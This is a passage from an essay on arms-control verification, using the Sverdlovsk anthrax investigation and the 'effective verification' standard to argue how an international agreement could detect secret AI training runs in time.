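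The dispute lasted until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and Meselson led a team of researchers to the city. Two pathologists there, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. In 1993 they and American colleagues reported that damage in 42 victims pointed to inhaled anthrax.

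Meselson, Jeanne Guillemin and the rest of the team also interviewed survivors and families to work out where the victims had been. They reported in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility to the edge of the city. Farm animals had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people fell ill.

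Contaminated meat could hardly have caused a pattern of cases that followed the wind. The autopsies, the map of victims and the weather records also started from separate observations. Together they established where the anthrax came from, but not exactly what the facility had been making or why.

More evidence of the kind available in 1980 would probably not have helped, because another satellite picture of the facility or another second-hand account of many deaths would have fitted either explanation. When layers disagree, a verifier should look for an observation that the competing explanations predict differently, such as whether the victims had breathed in the spores or eaten them. Evidence on this point existed within weeks of the outbreak, but outsiders waited more than a decade for access to it.

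### Detection in time or certainty

A state that insists on certainty before responding may have to wait as long as the researchers did at Sverdlovsk. American officials have used a more practical standard, usually called effective verification. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Ronald Reagan, told the Senate during its 1988 review of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that this meant the United States had to be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit.

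This standard depends on timing as much as accuracy. Suppose a secret training run takes 90 days and the other side needs 30 days to respond effectively. The verifier then has to detect the run within 60 days. If its checks have an independent 50 percent chance of success each month, they will detect 75 percent of runs by that deadline. Over the full 90 days they would detect 87.5 percent, but the detections in the last 30 days would come too late to stop the violator from benefiting.

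Even several good layers cannot provide certainty. If all six layers in the earlier example detect nothing and their errors are independent, the probability of a violation falls from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent. Seeking more certainty can also expose more of the prover's secrets. In the 1967 weapons test, raising access from the lowest level to the highest increased the number of classified facts exposed from 34 to 112, and the inspectors still made mistakes. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that inspectors would need complete access to the destruction process to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real.

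Supporters of a stricter standard can reply that a small deliberate violation reveals bad intentions, and that an official who wants to save the agreement can always call a violation insignificant. The first point is a good reason to investigate small violations, but not to leave the agreement over every one. The second is harder to answer for AI, because better algorithms will let the same amount of computing produce a more dangerous model each year.

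Negotiators could reduce disputes by agreeing in advance on the size of run the verifier must detect, how soon, and with what probability. They could revise the size as algorithms improve. Testers could then plant runs of the agreed size and count how many the verifier caught before the deadline.
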